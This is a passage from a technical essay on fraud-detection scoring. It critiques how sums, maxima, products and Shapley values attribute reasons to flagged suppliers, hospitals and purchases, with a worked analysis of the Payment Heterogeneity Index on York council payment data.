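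Whether that is a loss depends on why B's values are high. If the three features are independent, B's combination is strange and belongs near the top. If they tend to rise together, as they would for boiler repairers, the sum overstates how strange B is.

### Too many ordinary parts

For an ordinary record, a tail probability p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −log p averages 1. Each independent indicator therefore adds 1 point on average to the record's score, and an ordinary record scored on 20 indicators averages about 20.

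If a supplier has A's price, which contributes 6.21, and all its other parts have their average value of 1, its total with three indicators is 8.21, and only about 1.2% of ordinary suppliers score higher. With 20 indicators its total is 25.21, and about 12% of ordinary suppliers score higher because their routine parts add up by chance. The price is as rare as before, but its share of the displayed score falls from 76% to 25%, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that it is a minor matter. Showing the tail probability next to each contribution would prevent this misreading, but it would not move the supplier back up the queue.

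Each indicator added to a summed score makes the existing reasons count for less. Designers are often tempted to add more because each one might catch something new and a longer list of reasons looks more thorough. Using the maximum instead of the sum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 20 indicators, about 4% of ordinary suppliers have any part as large as 6.21, compared with 0.6% with three indicators.

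### What an average can hide

Averages make the problem worse, because no part can add more than its own weight to the score. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) studies software that reads invoices and bank statements, and wants to stop a good average from hiding errors in amounts or account numbers. He proves that for any weighted average of two or more parts, with every weight above zero, one system can have a better average than another while being worse on the part that matters most. He calls this compensatory masking.

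The same argument applies to records if high scores mean "unusual" instead of "good". Suppose the critical part has weight w. A record that scores 1 on that part and 0 on every other part has a weighted average of w. A record that scores b on every part has a weighted average of b. If b is between w and 1, the second record ranks higher, even though the first is more unusual on the critical part.

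Suppose an index has ten equally weighted parts, and one of them is whether the supplier's bank account belongs to the officer who approves its invoices. If this is true of a supplier that otherwise looks normal, the supplier scores 0.10. A slightly odd supplier with 0.15 on every part scores 0.15 and goes ahead of it in the queue. Raising the weight of the bank account part helps, but even at a weight of 0.5, a supplier with 0.6 on every part would rank higher.

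This proves only that such pairs can exist, and how often they occur in real spending data has to be measured. Sums of negative logarithms are less vulnerable than averages because a single part can grow much larger than the rest, but that growth is limited. In a group of N records, no tail probability can be below 1/N, so no part can exceed ln N. With 10,000 suppliers, the most extreme price possible contributes 9.21 points, and a few mildly unusual parts can add up to that.

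Lonkar concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that have passed a separate limit on each critical error, but should not be used to decide whether they pass. An audit office could apply a similar rule by sending every record with a matching bank account to a reviewer, whatever its total score. It should use few such overrides, because a cut-off that one ordinary record in 100 exceeds will add about 100 false flags for every 10,000 records, and a second such cut-off will add roughly as many again.

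### Three systems built on real spending

Indicator ensembles can put many kinds of fraud into a single queue. Westerski, Kanagasabai and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable anomaly detection for procurement fraud identification*, built one for a large government organisation in Singapore. They modelled each type of fraud with its own statistical indicator, 48 in all, and devised a common way to express severity so that indicators that work differently could be compared. Ensembles then combine the evidence from several indicators into one score per transaction, which goes to a procurement audit officer. On about 216,000 transactions from four years, the system detected suspicious transactions with 67.1% precision.

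That is a very good figure for this kind of work. About two flags in three held up, compared with about one in nine in the invented office that screened 10,000 payments. But precision doesn't count the cases the system missed, and it would be the same if the officers had never seen an indicator's name. Westerski and colleagues report that their approach helped them with the problem of explaining anomalies. Their experience of working with a procurement department gives this some weight, but they are still judging a system they designed themselves.

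In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) built a ranking of US hospitals from parts that are much more separate. They analysed 11.2 million Medicare claims that 7,661 hospitals and other inpatient providers made in 2017, using three detectors, each on a different view of the data.

The first detector is a regression that predicts what Medicare spends on each patient from five years of medical history, chronic conditions and location. It also gives each hospital a coefficient, which is the extra cost per stay that the patients' histories don't explain. The second detector looks at how often each hospital uses each of more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes, and searches for small groups of codes that the hospital uses in an unusual way. The third compares the hospital's billing categories with those of hospitals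 that treat similar patients, and converts the differences into dollars.

Shekhar and colleagues combine the three rankings by having the detectors vote in each round on which remaining hospital is the most suspicious. The final rank is not a sum, so an auditor can't divide it into a percentage from each detector. The auditor instead gets three reasons, each in its own units: an excess cost per stay, a set of diagnosis and procedure codes, and a comparison with named billing categories. These are arguably more useful than percentages because each one leads to specific claims the auditor can retrieve.

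The researchers checked the ranking against thousands of Department of Justice press releases announcing Medicare cases. About one hospital in 20 appears in them, but 21 of the 50 top-ranked hospitals do, roughly eight times as many as random selection would find. The true hit rate may be higher, since the department cannot pursue every fraud. The study later appeared in a policy journal as *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (2025).

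This is good evidence for the ranking but little evidence for the reasons. The researchers matched hospitals by name, so a hospital counts as a hit even if the department's case was about kickbacks for referrals and the detectors had flagged its diagnosis codes. To test the reasons, somebody would have to compare the flagged codes with the conduct in each case.

The last of the three systems is the set of provider profiles from Park and Brociner, which split the billing for each procedure into scale (total billing) times service mix (the procedure's share). Their employer, Falcon Health, has a commercial interest in the results, because the profiles are part of its fraud-review system, and it also supplied the data. The latest version covers 1.27 million Medicare providers over ten quarters, and its purpose is to answer five questions for a reviewer:

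1. How large is the provider's practice, and how has its size changed?
2. Which procedures or families of services are typical of it?
3. Which of them account for a change in dollars or in the mix?
4. If the provider bills a code for the first time, is the code related to its earlier work, a replacement for an old code, new to everybody, or merely new to this dataset?
5. How does the billing that one insurer sees differ from the provider's wider Medicare billing, allowing for coverage and timing?

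Designers rarely write down the questions before the ranking, and it is welcome that these did. One of their cases shows why they included the fourth question. A nurse practitioner's billing rose from $26.00 million to $93.38 million while the main billing code changed. Both the old and new codes are for skin grafts from donors, so the mix of services hardly changed when measured by family, though it looks like a move into new work when measured by code. The reviewer should therefore ask about the growth rather than about a new line of business. The split between scale and mix, though exact, depends on how finely the designer divides up the services.

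Even when a score is an exact product of its factors, the dollars attributed to each factor also depend on the order in which the factors are changed. Suppose a practice grows from $200,000 to $400,000 while knee braces go from 5% to 15% of its billing. Billing for braces rises by $50,000, from $10,000 to $60,000. If scale is changed first, it accounts for $10,000 of the rise and mix for $40,000. If mix is changed first, scale accounts for $30,000 and mix for $20,000. A reviewer who sees only one of these splits may mistake it for a fact about the practice, without realizing that it depends on the order of the calculation.

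For the national review queue, Park and Brociner calculate four part scores: scale, mix, newly used codes, and billing under codes missing from the system's dictionary of procedures. Each part score is √(U × M), where U is the provider's percentile for unusualness and M is its percentile for the money involved. A provider in the 99th percentile for unusualness but the 4th for money scores only about 0.20, which keeps trivial sums out of the queue. A provider's place in the queue depends on the largest of its four part scores.

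The fourth part had a serious flaw in a set of scores that the company froze for a retrospective check. In about 96% of rows, the provider billed nothing outside the dictionary, so the raw value was zero, and the percentile formula placed all these tied zeros near the 96th percentile. Because the queue used each row's largest part, about 89% of rows got the same score, and their order depended on the amount billed and the provider's identification number. Under such a maximum rule, one badly scaled part can distort the whole queue. Park and Brociner found and reported the flaw themselves, and they plan to correct the formula.

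The queue also changes a great deal from one quarter to the next. The rank correlations are low, at 0.262 and 0.237, and only about 350 to 370 of the top 1,000 providers were still there a quarter later. Some turnover is natural in a ranking based on recent change, but most of the list will go out of date if an office works through it slowly.

In the retrospective check, the company looked for the 83 providers that Medicare later expelled. Six appeared among the 1,000 places that made up the top 250 in each quarter. That is 218 times as many as random selection would find, a larger improvement than the hospital ranking's eightfold one. Precision was still only 0.6%, against 42% for the top 50 hospitals, because expulsions are so rare. Five of the six cases concerned failed site visits or reporting duties, and only one abusive billing.

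Park and Brociner have not yet tested the profiles on reviewers. They propose a blinded comparison in which analysts would rate the explanations and record how long they needed to understand a case.

### Choosing between sums, maxima, rules and lists

A summed score is well suited to detecting schemes that leave weak traces in several places, as supplier B's pattern might. It works best when it has few parts and each measures something different. An auditor can also account for the whole score, because its parts add up to the total.

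Using the largest part as the score suits offices where one extreme value is enough to justify a review. Triage is easier because each flag has one main reason and one obvious document to request. The designer must ensure that a given value is equally rare on every part, and check for ties. The auditor should still see the smaller parts, because one of them may point to an innocent explanation.

Park and Brociner use a compromise in their queues for individual insurers. The combined score is P + 0.25(1 − P)C, where P is the strongest part score from either the insurer's own data or the wider Medicare data, and C is the strongest from the other source. If P is 0.90 and C is 0.80, the combined score is 0.92. Even a C of 1 would raise it only to 0.925, so supporting evidence can reorder close cases but can't outweigh a much stronger single part. The design seems sensible, although the 0.25 is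 a judgement.

Rules are better for facts that matter even when everything else looks normal, such as the matching bank account. Rules need no reference group, and a reviewer can explain one to a supplier in a sentence. But they only catch what somebody thought of in advance, and a supplier who learns that invoices above £10,000 need a second signature can split an £18,000 bill into two invoices of £9,000 each.

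With separate lists, an office doesn't have to decide how much a strange price should count compared with a rushed tender. *Red flags in public procurement* (Salazar, 2024), a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, builds on a method for calculating a list of risk indicators at different points in the procurement process. An office can also send pricing flags to someone who knows the contracts and bank-detail flags to an investigator. However, the lists together can flag too many records. If an office kept 48 independent lists and each picked out 1% of ordinary records, about 38% of ordinary records would appear on at least one.

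For most offices, the best starting point is probably a few rules for critical facts, followed by a queue ordered by the largest part, with the total shown so that reviewers don't overlook a case like B's. None of the three systems was used to compare reviewers' decisions under different ways of combining the parts, so this advice is based on the arithmetic and the enquiries each kind of flag calls for.

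## A worked case: the Payment Heterogeneity Index on York council payments

The Payment Heterogeneity Index (PHI), which Christodoulides proposed in May 2026, multiplies its parts rather than adding them. It scores suppliers rather than individual payments, using only the amounts each supplier received. The score is high when those amounts cluster at several levels, are skewed, include extreme values, or vary by large sums. Christodoulides tested it on payments by City of York Council, an English local authority. The formulas, settings and many of the results are public, so readers can recompute the scores and trace the reasons for a flag.

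### From 38,966 payments to 119 suppliers

The York file covers May to October 2025 and holds 38,966 payments worth about £169 million. Christodoulides removed 681 refunds, credits and other entries that were zero or negative. He merged variant spellings of supplier names, which left 1,896 suppliers. He kept the 119 with at least 50 payments, because payment levels are hard to estimate from fewer. These suppliers received 70% of the payments but only 39% of the money, so most of the council's spending is outside the index. He recommends rules and manual review for that spending.

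Removing the negative entries may have left some payments in the data twice. According to City of York Council's *All Payments to Suppliers* (2015), the council corrects a payment coded to the wrong department by entering a negative amount there and a new positive amount under the right one. If the original payment was £5,000, deleting the negative entry leaves two payments of £5,000. Nobody has reported how many of the 681 entries were such corrections, so the effect could be trivial. An office could avoid this by first pairing off the corrections, whose transaction numbers usually begin with J.

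The next step puts all amounts on one scale:

scaled amount = (amount − median) / IQR

The interquartile range (IQR) is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The IQR and the median both come from the whole dataset, so one unit is the same sum of money for every supplier.

Christodoulides then fits each supplier's amounts with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. Each curve has a centre μ, a spread s and a weight π, the share of payments it accounts for. A supplier that usually charges either about £1,000 or about £9,000 would need two curves. Adding curves always improves the fit, so he chooses the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters:

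BIC = p ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here n is the number of payments, L measures how well the curves fit, and p is the number of parameters, which is 3k − 1 for k curves. He allows at most four curves and no more than one for every 25 payments, and he drops any curve with a weight below 5%.

### The four components

The index is the product of four components, each of which is at least 1:

PHI = M × A × T × D

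Modality, M, is the number of bell curves, k.

Asymmetry, A, compares the upper and lower halves of the middle of the distribution. If Q₂₅, Q₅₀ and Q₇₅ are the supplier's quartiles, then

A = 1 + |(Q₇₅ + Q₂₅ − 2Q₅₀) / (Q₇₅ − Q₂₅)|

With quartiles of £400, £500 and £1,000, the fraction is 400/600 and A is 1.67. It can't exceed 2.

Tail behaviour, T, compares the range of the middle 90% of payments with the range of the middle 50%:

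T = 1 + |ln((Q₉₅ − Q₅ + ε) / (Q₇₅ − Q₂₅ + ε))|

The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. York's top-scoring supplier has a T of 4.43, so the wider range is about 31 times the narrower one.

Structural dispersion, D, combines the spreads of the curves with the distances between them. If curve 1 has the largest weight, and dᵢ is the distance from its centre to the centre of curve i, then

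D = 1 + π₁s₁ + Σ πᵢsᵢ ln(1 + dᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other curves. The logarithm stops one very distant curve from dominating the result.

### Turning the product into percentages

A product has no natural percentages, but its logarithm is a sum:

ln(PHI) = ln(M) + ln(A) + ln(T) + ln(D)

The share of a component X is its term divided by the total, or ln(X)/ln(PHI). For the top supplier, the product is 2 × 1.215 × 4.430 × 27.853, or about 300, which gives the following shares.

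| Component | Value | Logarithm | Share | Score if this component were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 2.00 | 0.693 | 12% | 150 |
| Asymmetry | 1.22 | 0.195 | 3% | 247 |
| Tail behaviour | 4.43 | 1.488 | 26% | 68 |
| Structural dispersion | 27.85 | 3.327 | 58% | 11 |
| PHI | 300 | 5.703 | | |

The arithmetic is exact, but the percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the score's logarithm, and most people will assume they are shares of the score itself. Here the score is 300. Modality has a share of 12%, but removing it would halve the score. Removing structural dispersion, which has a share of 58%, would reduce the score by 96%.

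Christodoulides says that multiplying without coefficients avoids the need to calibrate weights. *CBDC Stress Test in a Dual-Currency Setting* (2025) uses the same decomposition for a more general index, in which each factor is raised to a power w and contributes w log(X). PHI sets every w to 1, which is also a choice of weights. The formulas add further weighting, because asymmetry can at most double a score and modality can at most quadruple it, while the other two components have no fixed ceiling. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) similarly found that the stated weights in additive indices hardly ever matched the variables' real influence. In York, tail behaviour contributes most on average, but structural dispersion contributes most for each of the top four suppliers.

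### What an auditor would check in three suppliers

Christodoulides discusses five suppliers in detail. Three of them show how the components relate to an enquiry. The table gives each component's value, with its share in brackets.

| | Supplier B | Supplier C | Supplier D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of the payment levels | £1,210; £8,967 | £426; £911; £1,966 | £2,187; £3,105; £3,208; £3,720 |
| Modality | 2.00 (24%) | 3.00 (57%) | 4.00 (53%) |
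| Asymmetry | 1.70 (19%) | 1.32 (15%) | 1.62 (18%) |
| Tail behaviour | 2.14 (27%) | 1.61 (25%) | 2.08 (28%) |
| Structural dispersion | 2.36 (30%) | 1.07 (4%) | 1.01 (0.2%) |
| PHI | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank among 119 | 21st | 79th | 34th |

Supplier B provides engineering consultancy and other professional services. About half of its payments are near £1,210 and about half are near £8,967, and the largest is £36,251. An auditor should ask whether the contract allows for both levels, and match the larger payments to approved milestones or separate pieces of work. Several payments are for exactly £1,513, which could be a standard fee or the same invoice paid more than once. *Data analytics tests used by Councils*, an annex to a UK government report, also suggests looking for spending above the contract amount and for payments kept just below the level at which the council must seek quotations.

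The shares are all between 19% and 30%, so they help little in choosing among these checks. The two centres and the ledger's spending categories are much more informative. The categories showed that professional fees appear at both levels. Christodoulides points out that the charts by category are separate from the index, and he wants the index to prompt this kind of follow-up.

Supplier C provides temporary staff. He suggests that its three levels correspond to pay grades. This is plausible, but an invoice for temporary staff is a rate multiplied by hours, so the levels could equally reflect one day's work, two days' and a full week's. The auditor would need timesheets and the agreed rates to tell which, and she would probably never be asked to check a supplier with a score this low.

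Supplier D provides residential care, so the obvious check is to compare its payments with the agreed weekly rates and the number of days each resident stayed. City of York Council's *Adult care support charges* lists a rate of £940 a week for a nursing home with dementia care. Four weeks at that rate come to £3,760, close to the supplier's top level of £3,720. This may be a coincidence, and an auditor would need the rates that applied to these residents in 2025, but might be able to explain all four levels after one phone call.

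The comparison between B and D supports part of the case for the index. B has half as many payment levels as D but ranks higher, because its levels are further apart and more spread out. However, Christodoulides is wrong that structural dispersion has a "moderating effect" on Supplier D. No component can be below 1, so a low value can't lower the score. Supplier D's four ordinary care-home prices were enough to rank it above 85 other suppliers.

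A low score also doesn't mean that the billing is proper. Only one of the 70 suppliers in adult social care reached the top tier, which he takes as support for giving the sector a lower audit priority. But if a care home kept charging its usual weekly rate after a resident had left, its payment pattern would hardly change.

### Large shares of ordinary scores

York's Supplier A has the lowest score of the 119 suppliers, at 2.08, and tail behaviour accounts for 83% of it. All its payments are for services, and they centre on £487 within a range of £627. Its T is 1.84, compared with about 1.89 for a perfect bell curve, so its tails are, if anything, slightly shorter than normal. Christodoulides gives it a low priority and notes that the 83% is a share of a very low total. An auditor who saw only that tail behaviour made up 83% of the score would naturally give it a high priority.

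The same thing happens less visibly at the top of the list, because the shares measure each component against 1 and most suppliers are well above 1. The median supplier's logarithms are 0.693 for modality, 0.852 for tail behaviour and 0.182 for structural dispersion. If we subtract these from the top supplier's figures, modality contributes nothing, since two payment levels are typical in York. Tail behaviour falls from 1.49 to 0.64, while structural dispersion falls only slightly, to 3.14. These differences better explain why this supplier stands out from the others.

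Tail behaviour also rises for two different reasons. A supplier can have a few payments far from the rest, or it can charge almost the same amount most of the time, which shrinks the range of the middle 50%. The formula is very sensitive to the second pattern. Suppose a supplier charges exactly £500 for 90% of its visits and £1,000 for the other 10%, and the IQR for the whole council is £2,000. The middle 50% of the supplier's payments has a range of zero, so the formula divides by the tiny constant ε, and T comes to about 13.4. With two payment levels, the supplier's PHI is about 27, which would have put it among York's top 12. No supplier in that group has a T above 4.43, so York seems to have had no case like this in those six months, but it is not unusual for a supplier to charge a fixed fee and occasionally bill for a double visit.

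Christodoulides defines the top tier as the highest-scoring tenth of suppliers, so the index would pick out 12 of these 119 suppliers even if all of them billed normally. He says an office can move the cut-off to suit its capacity but should not carry it over to another dataset. Reviewers need to see the score as well as the tier, because the first supplier in York's top tier scored 300 and the twelfth about 22.

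### Bell curves are not payment levels

Modality is harder to explain to an auditor than it looks, because the number of bell curves that fits best can differ from the number of levels a person would see. In *An adequacy approach for deciding the number of clusters*, Hennig and Coretto (2020) show data with three clearly visible clusters whose tails are heavier than a bell curve's. BIC selects six curves because the extra curves fit the tails. They conclude that a method like BIC, which requires no judgement from the user, "should not be trusted naively".

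More data can make this worse, since small departures from a bell shape become easier to detect. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that, in Bayesian versions of these models, the probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong. This suggests that a supplier's modality in PHI could rise just because it sends more invoices, up to the limit of four. Modality can also rise with the number of payments because PHI allows at most one curve for every 25. A supplier with 50 to 74 payments can't have a modality above 2, however many prices it charges, and at least a quarter of York's 119 suppliers are in that range.

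Modality also changes in whole steps. Going from one curve to two doubles the score, and going from three to four raises it by a third, even if the larger number gives only a slightly better BIC. Supplier D's two middle levels, £3,105 and £3,208, are only about 3% apart. If the selected fit had merged them, the same invoices would have scored about 10.1 instead of 13.5. Supplier D ranks only three places above the lowest tier, so it would almost certainly have fallen into it.

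One remedy is to average over the possible numbers of curves. *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour* (Palma, McClean and colleagues, 2025) does this for television viewing, weighting each number by its BIC. If two curves had a weight of 0.55 and three had 0.45, modality would be 2.45, and a small change in the data would move it only slightly. The averaged count can still be wrong. When Palma and colleagues condensed their 17 features into four, the average estimate rose from 4.87 profiles per household to 9.16, and they had no true number to compare either estimate with.

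### Structural dispersion depends on the scale of the money

Christodoulides describes all the components as "scale-free", but structural dispersion is not, because it adds up spreads measured in units of the council-wide IQR. Modality is scale-free, as are asymmetry and tail behaviour when ε is negligible, because multiplying every payment by ten leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a supplier has a modality of 2, an asymmetry of 1.2 and a tail behaviour of 3. Its two curves have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and spreads of 1 and 10, and their centres are 50 units apart. Then

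D = 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 × ln(51) = 9.66

PHI is 69.6, and structural dispersion is the leading reason, with a share of 53%. Now suppose the supplier's payments stay exactly the same, but the IQR for the whole council is five times larger. The spreads become 0.2 and 2, and the distance becomes 10:

D = 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 × ln(11) = 2.12

PHI falls to 15.3, and structural dispersion's share drops to 28%. Tail behaviour now has the largest share, at 40%. So the auditor would get a different explanation of the same invoices because of what the council paid other suppliers.

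The IQR can change for mundane reasons. York's file includes 2,642 payments of up to £250, and a council that left such payments out would probably have a larger IQR. A larger IQR would lower some scores more than others. If York's IQR were five times larger, the third-ranked supplier's structural dispersion would fall from 7.25 to at most 2.25, and its score would fall from about 62 to 19 or less. The eleventh-ranked supplier gets almost nothing from structural dispersion, so its score would stay at about 23 and it would overtake the third.

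Christodoulides used one scale for the whole council so that larger gaps would represent larger sums at stake, which is reasonable for an audit office. But this conflicts with his statement that the tiers depend only on the structure of payments, not their size. Two suppliers with the same payment pattern, one billing in hundreds of pounds and the other in tens of thousands, get different scores. An office could scale each supplier by its own IQR and show the money at stake in a separate column, though it would then need another rule for suppliers whose middle payments are all identical.

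Distance also affects D only when multiplied by spread. If half of a supplier's invoices are about £1,000 and half about £100,000, with each group varying by only £20, then an IQR of £2,000 puts the centres 49.5 units apart and makes both spreads 0.01. D is then about 1.02, almost its lowest possible value, even though the two payment levels are £99,000 apart. Supplier D's curves are also very narrow, so its low structural dispersion doesn't by itself show that its prices are close together. The centres do show that, and an auditor should look at them first.

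### How much the York results support

The index has merits. It examines payments made after a contract is awarded, which procurement research has somewhat neglected, and it can detect an unusual pattern of payments even when no single payment looks unusual. Christodoulides used open data and published the formulas and settings, including the random seed. He repeatedly describes the work as a proof of concept that does not detect fraud. Most of the problems above are visible only because he was open about the method.

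PHI also ranks suppliers differently from the coefficient of variation, a simpler measure that divides the standard deviation by the average. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.31, and the twelfth supplier by PHI is 61st by the simpler measure. Without audit outcomes, nobody can say whether the suppliers PHI ranks highest are better ones to examine.

Christodoulides also notes that the 12 top-ranked suppliers account for 23.5% of spending in the sample. A plain list of the largest suppliers would capture a larger share. The top fifth by spending receive about 60% of the money, so the top tenth must receive at least 30%. Councils already use lists like this, according to *Data analytics tests used by Councils*.

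His own review of the five cases is the closest thing to a test of the explanations. He has worked as a Certified Fraud Examiner, so his view of what looks plausible deserves some weight. But he designed the index, and he chose four of the cases as examples of different numbers of payment levels. Only one of the five is in the top tier, and it remains unresolved. Its payments cluster around £3,088 and £154,625, and he lists large one-off contracts, variable prices and bundled invoices as possible innocent causes. The review therefore can't provide even a rough estimate of precision for the 12 flags.

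A further test is less impressive than it looks. Christodoulides asked whether high-scoring suppliers' payment levels cluster around amounts that recur across the council, as they might if approval limits influenced the bills. He found seven of these recurring amounts, or peaks, from £1,150 to £23,450. In the top tier, 53.4% of the curves' centres were within 10% of a peak, compared with 29.3% in the lowest tier. He shuffled the tier labels 5,000 times and reported a p-value of 0.0002.

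The peaks, however, came from the centres of the top tier's own curves, so those centres were bound to be near them. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. Shuffling the labels doesn't help, because the peaks still come from the real top tier. A fairer test would find new peaks after each shuffle, or use York's actual approval limits. Christodoulides accepts that the original test is not independent and leaves one based on real limits to future work.

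The upper peaks are also so close together that about 92% of the range from £9,945 to £25,795 falls within the 10% margin of a peak. Below £6,705, only payment levels between £1,035 and £1,265 do. Suppliers with larger payments would therefore tend to pass the test whether or not any limit influenced them.

The test also uses more centres than the suppliers could have. It counts 148 for the 12 suppliers in the top tier, although four curves each would give at most 48, and the modalities reported for them add up to 32. The lowest tier has 969 centres for 83 suppliers, when the maximum is 332. The paper doesn't explain either figure. If the same suppliers appear many times, the p-value is too small, because the shuffling treats every centre as a separate piece of evidence. A chart in the paper also gives the proportions near a peak as about 41% and 27% instead of 53.4% and 29.3%. It would be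 unwise to rely on the test until these discrepancies are explained.

Christodoulides also writes that the index reduces investigators' cognitive load and speeds up triage. He measured neither effect, and he was the only auditor who used the scores. He proposes blinded case reviews and user trials as future work, which are needed to support the claim.

In the meantime, anyone could run an easier check by scoring the months after October 2025 with the same settings and seeing whether the same suppliers rank highest, and for the same reasons. The open file he used, City of York Council's *Payments to Suppliers* (2025), was still receiving updates in April 2026.

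## Explaining a learned score with Shapley values

An index like PHI measures how unusual a record is, but many unusual records are not worth an auditor's time. Babarytskyi and colleagues give two examples from the Ukrainian food purchases they screened. One buyer paid 140 hryvnias a kilogram for sugar that usually costs 35. Another paid 385 hryvnias for a bottle of oil when the usual price was 95. Both prices are about four times the usual one, but the oil came in a five-litre bottle and the reference prices were for one-litre bottles. Only the sugar purchase deserved a closer look.

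Rules can correct for some innocent causes of a high price, such as bottle size, but nobody can write a rule for every one. An office can therefore add a second stage, in which a model learns from past verdicts and ranks items by how likely a reviewer is to confirm them. The score from such a model is often not a sum of separate contributions from each feature. If the model combines hundreds of decision trees, for example, the effect of a high price may depend on the item's description, and the calculation has no separate term for price. Somebody has to choose a method for dividing these joint effects among the features. A popular choice is Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

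### A Shapley value by hand

Suppose a model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 100, based only on whether its price is high and whether its description is unusual for its group.

| | Ordinary description | Odd description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price | 10 | 10 |
| High price | 30 | 90 |

A purchase with a high price and an odd description scores 90. Compared with an ordinary purchase, which scores 10, there are 80 points to explain. We can start from the ordinary purchase and change one feature at a time. If the price changes first, the risk rises from 10 to 30, and the description then takes it to 90, so the price gets 20 points and the description 60. If the description changes first, it adds nothing, and the price then adds all 80. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

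price = (20 + 80)/2 = 50, description = (60 + 0)/2 = 30.

With more features, the method is the same. If v(S) is the average score when the features in S take the record's values and the rest take values from the background, then the contribution of feature j is

φⱼ = the average, over all orders, of v(features before j, plus j) − v(features before j).

The contributions always add up to the difference between the record's score and the average background score. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists other desirable properties of an attribution, such as giving no credit to a feature the model does not use and equal credit to two features that play the same role. Shapley values are usually justified as the only method that satisfies a standard set of these properties.

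However, an ordinary price would lower the risk score by more than the 50 points attributed to price. At an ordinary price, this purchase would score 10, a fall of 80. With an ordinary description, it would score 30, a fall of 60. These two falls add up to 140 because each includes the joint effect, which the Shapley value splits equally. An auditor would therefore be wrong to subtract 50 from 90 and conclude that the purchase would score 40 at an ordinary price.

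When a score is already a sum, the Shapley value of each component is the component minus its average over the background. The £42,000 cleaning payment had components of 9, 4 and 1. If the background is the group that supplied the averages and standard deviations, every squared distance averages exactly 1, so the Shapley values are 8, 3 and 0. The number of payments is then no longer listed as a reason, although the payment and its score are unchanged.

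### The background can change the main reason

The hand calculation used one ordinary purchase as its background. Other choices give different answers for the same purchase and the same model.

| Background | Price | Description | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Half ordinary, half with odd descriptions and ordinary prices | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| High-priced purchases with ordinary descriptions | 0 | 60 | 60 |

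In the last row, price contributes nothing because everything in the background is expensive too. That background suits an auditor working through a queue of expensive items who wants to know why this one is near the top. The first background suits an auditor who wants to know why the item entered the queue. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat Shapley values as contrastive explanations, with the background as the point of contrast. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that nobody can interpret the values properly without access to the background, and describes the choice of background as often arbitrary.

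Even a sensible-looking background can produce odd results. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm with a model that recommends only men who are good at lifting. The model treats the two features identically, but for an applicant with both, one common version of the method gives lifting 0.45 of the credit and being male 0.05. This is because 90% of the background applicants are male, so being male hardly distinguishes this applicant.

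Another version fills in missing features only from background records that resemble the case on the features already known. This avoids scoring impossible combinations but can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. If the firm's model used only sex, and every good lifter in the data were male, this version would give lifting half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real diabetes model that used only three of its ten features. They conclude that the many versions in use make the claim of uniqueness meaningless.

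### Ranking food prices in Ukraine

Babarytskyi and colleagues built a system for Prozorro with both a screening stage and a learned ranking stage, and tested it on 16,103 food items. To make prices comparable, the system first reads pack sizes from descriptions such as "sour cream 20%, 350 g" and converts prices to hryvnias per kilogram or litre. It then groups items by unit and product code, merges small groups into broader categories, and splits large groups by the words in their descriptions, so that it doesn't compare yoghurt with hard cheese. This left 15,034 items in 320 groups, with a median of 24 items each. The system doesn't analyse the remaining items because it has too few similar purchases to compare them with.

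Screening then measures how far each price is from its group's median:

z = (log price − median log price) / spread.

The system removes extreme prices before it estimates the median and spread, because one huge payment could otherwise inflate the standard deviation enough to go undetected. It also keeps the spread at 0.15 or above so that ordinary variation in a very uniform group doesn't raise flags. If the spread for sugar were 0.3, a price four times the median would have a z of 1.39/0.3, or about 4.6. Screening flags any price with a z of 4 or more, along with extreme prices and some smaller deviations that are also unusual for their quantity or month.

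The ranking model takes 19 features, including z, the size of the group, the quantity, and how much the description differs from others in the group. No feature identifies the product. In an early version, an item at twelve times the usual price got a lower risk than items with moderate deviations, because the model had learned a quirk of its small training sample. The researchers therefore made the model monotone in the size of z, so a larger deviation cannot lower the risk if the other features stay the same.

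They measured the result by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each confirmed item in the ranked list. If the confirmed items are in places 1, 2 and 4, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. If they are in places 2, 5 and 10, it is 0.40.

The first version of the system, which only screened, scored 0.49. A simple rule that flags prices more than three standard deviations from average scored 0.51, and ECOD, which adds up tail probabilities, scored 0.29 within the system's groups. The ranking model reached 0.81. At its chosen threshold, 64% of the items it flagged were worth attention, compared with 34% for the first version, and it still caught about four-fifths of all the items worth attention. An audit office's queue would shrink by more than half.

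But the improvement depends heavily on who decides which items are worth attention. A language model produced the labels. One of the researchers, who is not an auditor, checked 80 of them. He confirmed 12 items that the language model had rejected and rejected two that it had confirmed. With his corrections, the ranking model's average precision fell to 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the first version. The 95% interval for this gain of 0.12 runs from −0.04 to 0.33, so the gain could be zero. The gain over the simple rule was only 0.09, which was also not significant.

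It is unclear whether his corrections improved the labels. Most of the 12 were for goods with poor reference prices, such as vanilla sugar compared with ordinary sugar, and he took those prices literally. Six of the 12 were for items that the first version had not flagged. Each of those represents about 60 items in the full data, so a few doubtful verdicts change the result a lot. No professional auditor took part, so nobody knows which set of labels is closer to what an auditor would want.

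### Faithful contributions that add little insight

The system shows each feature's contribution in points on the 0–100 risk scale, measured against a background of 100 low-risk items from the same selection. An exact calculation would need 2¹⁹ combinations of features, about 524,000, so the software samples 24 random orders of the features and averages the results.

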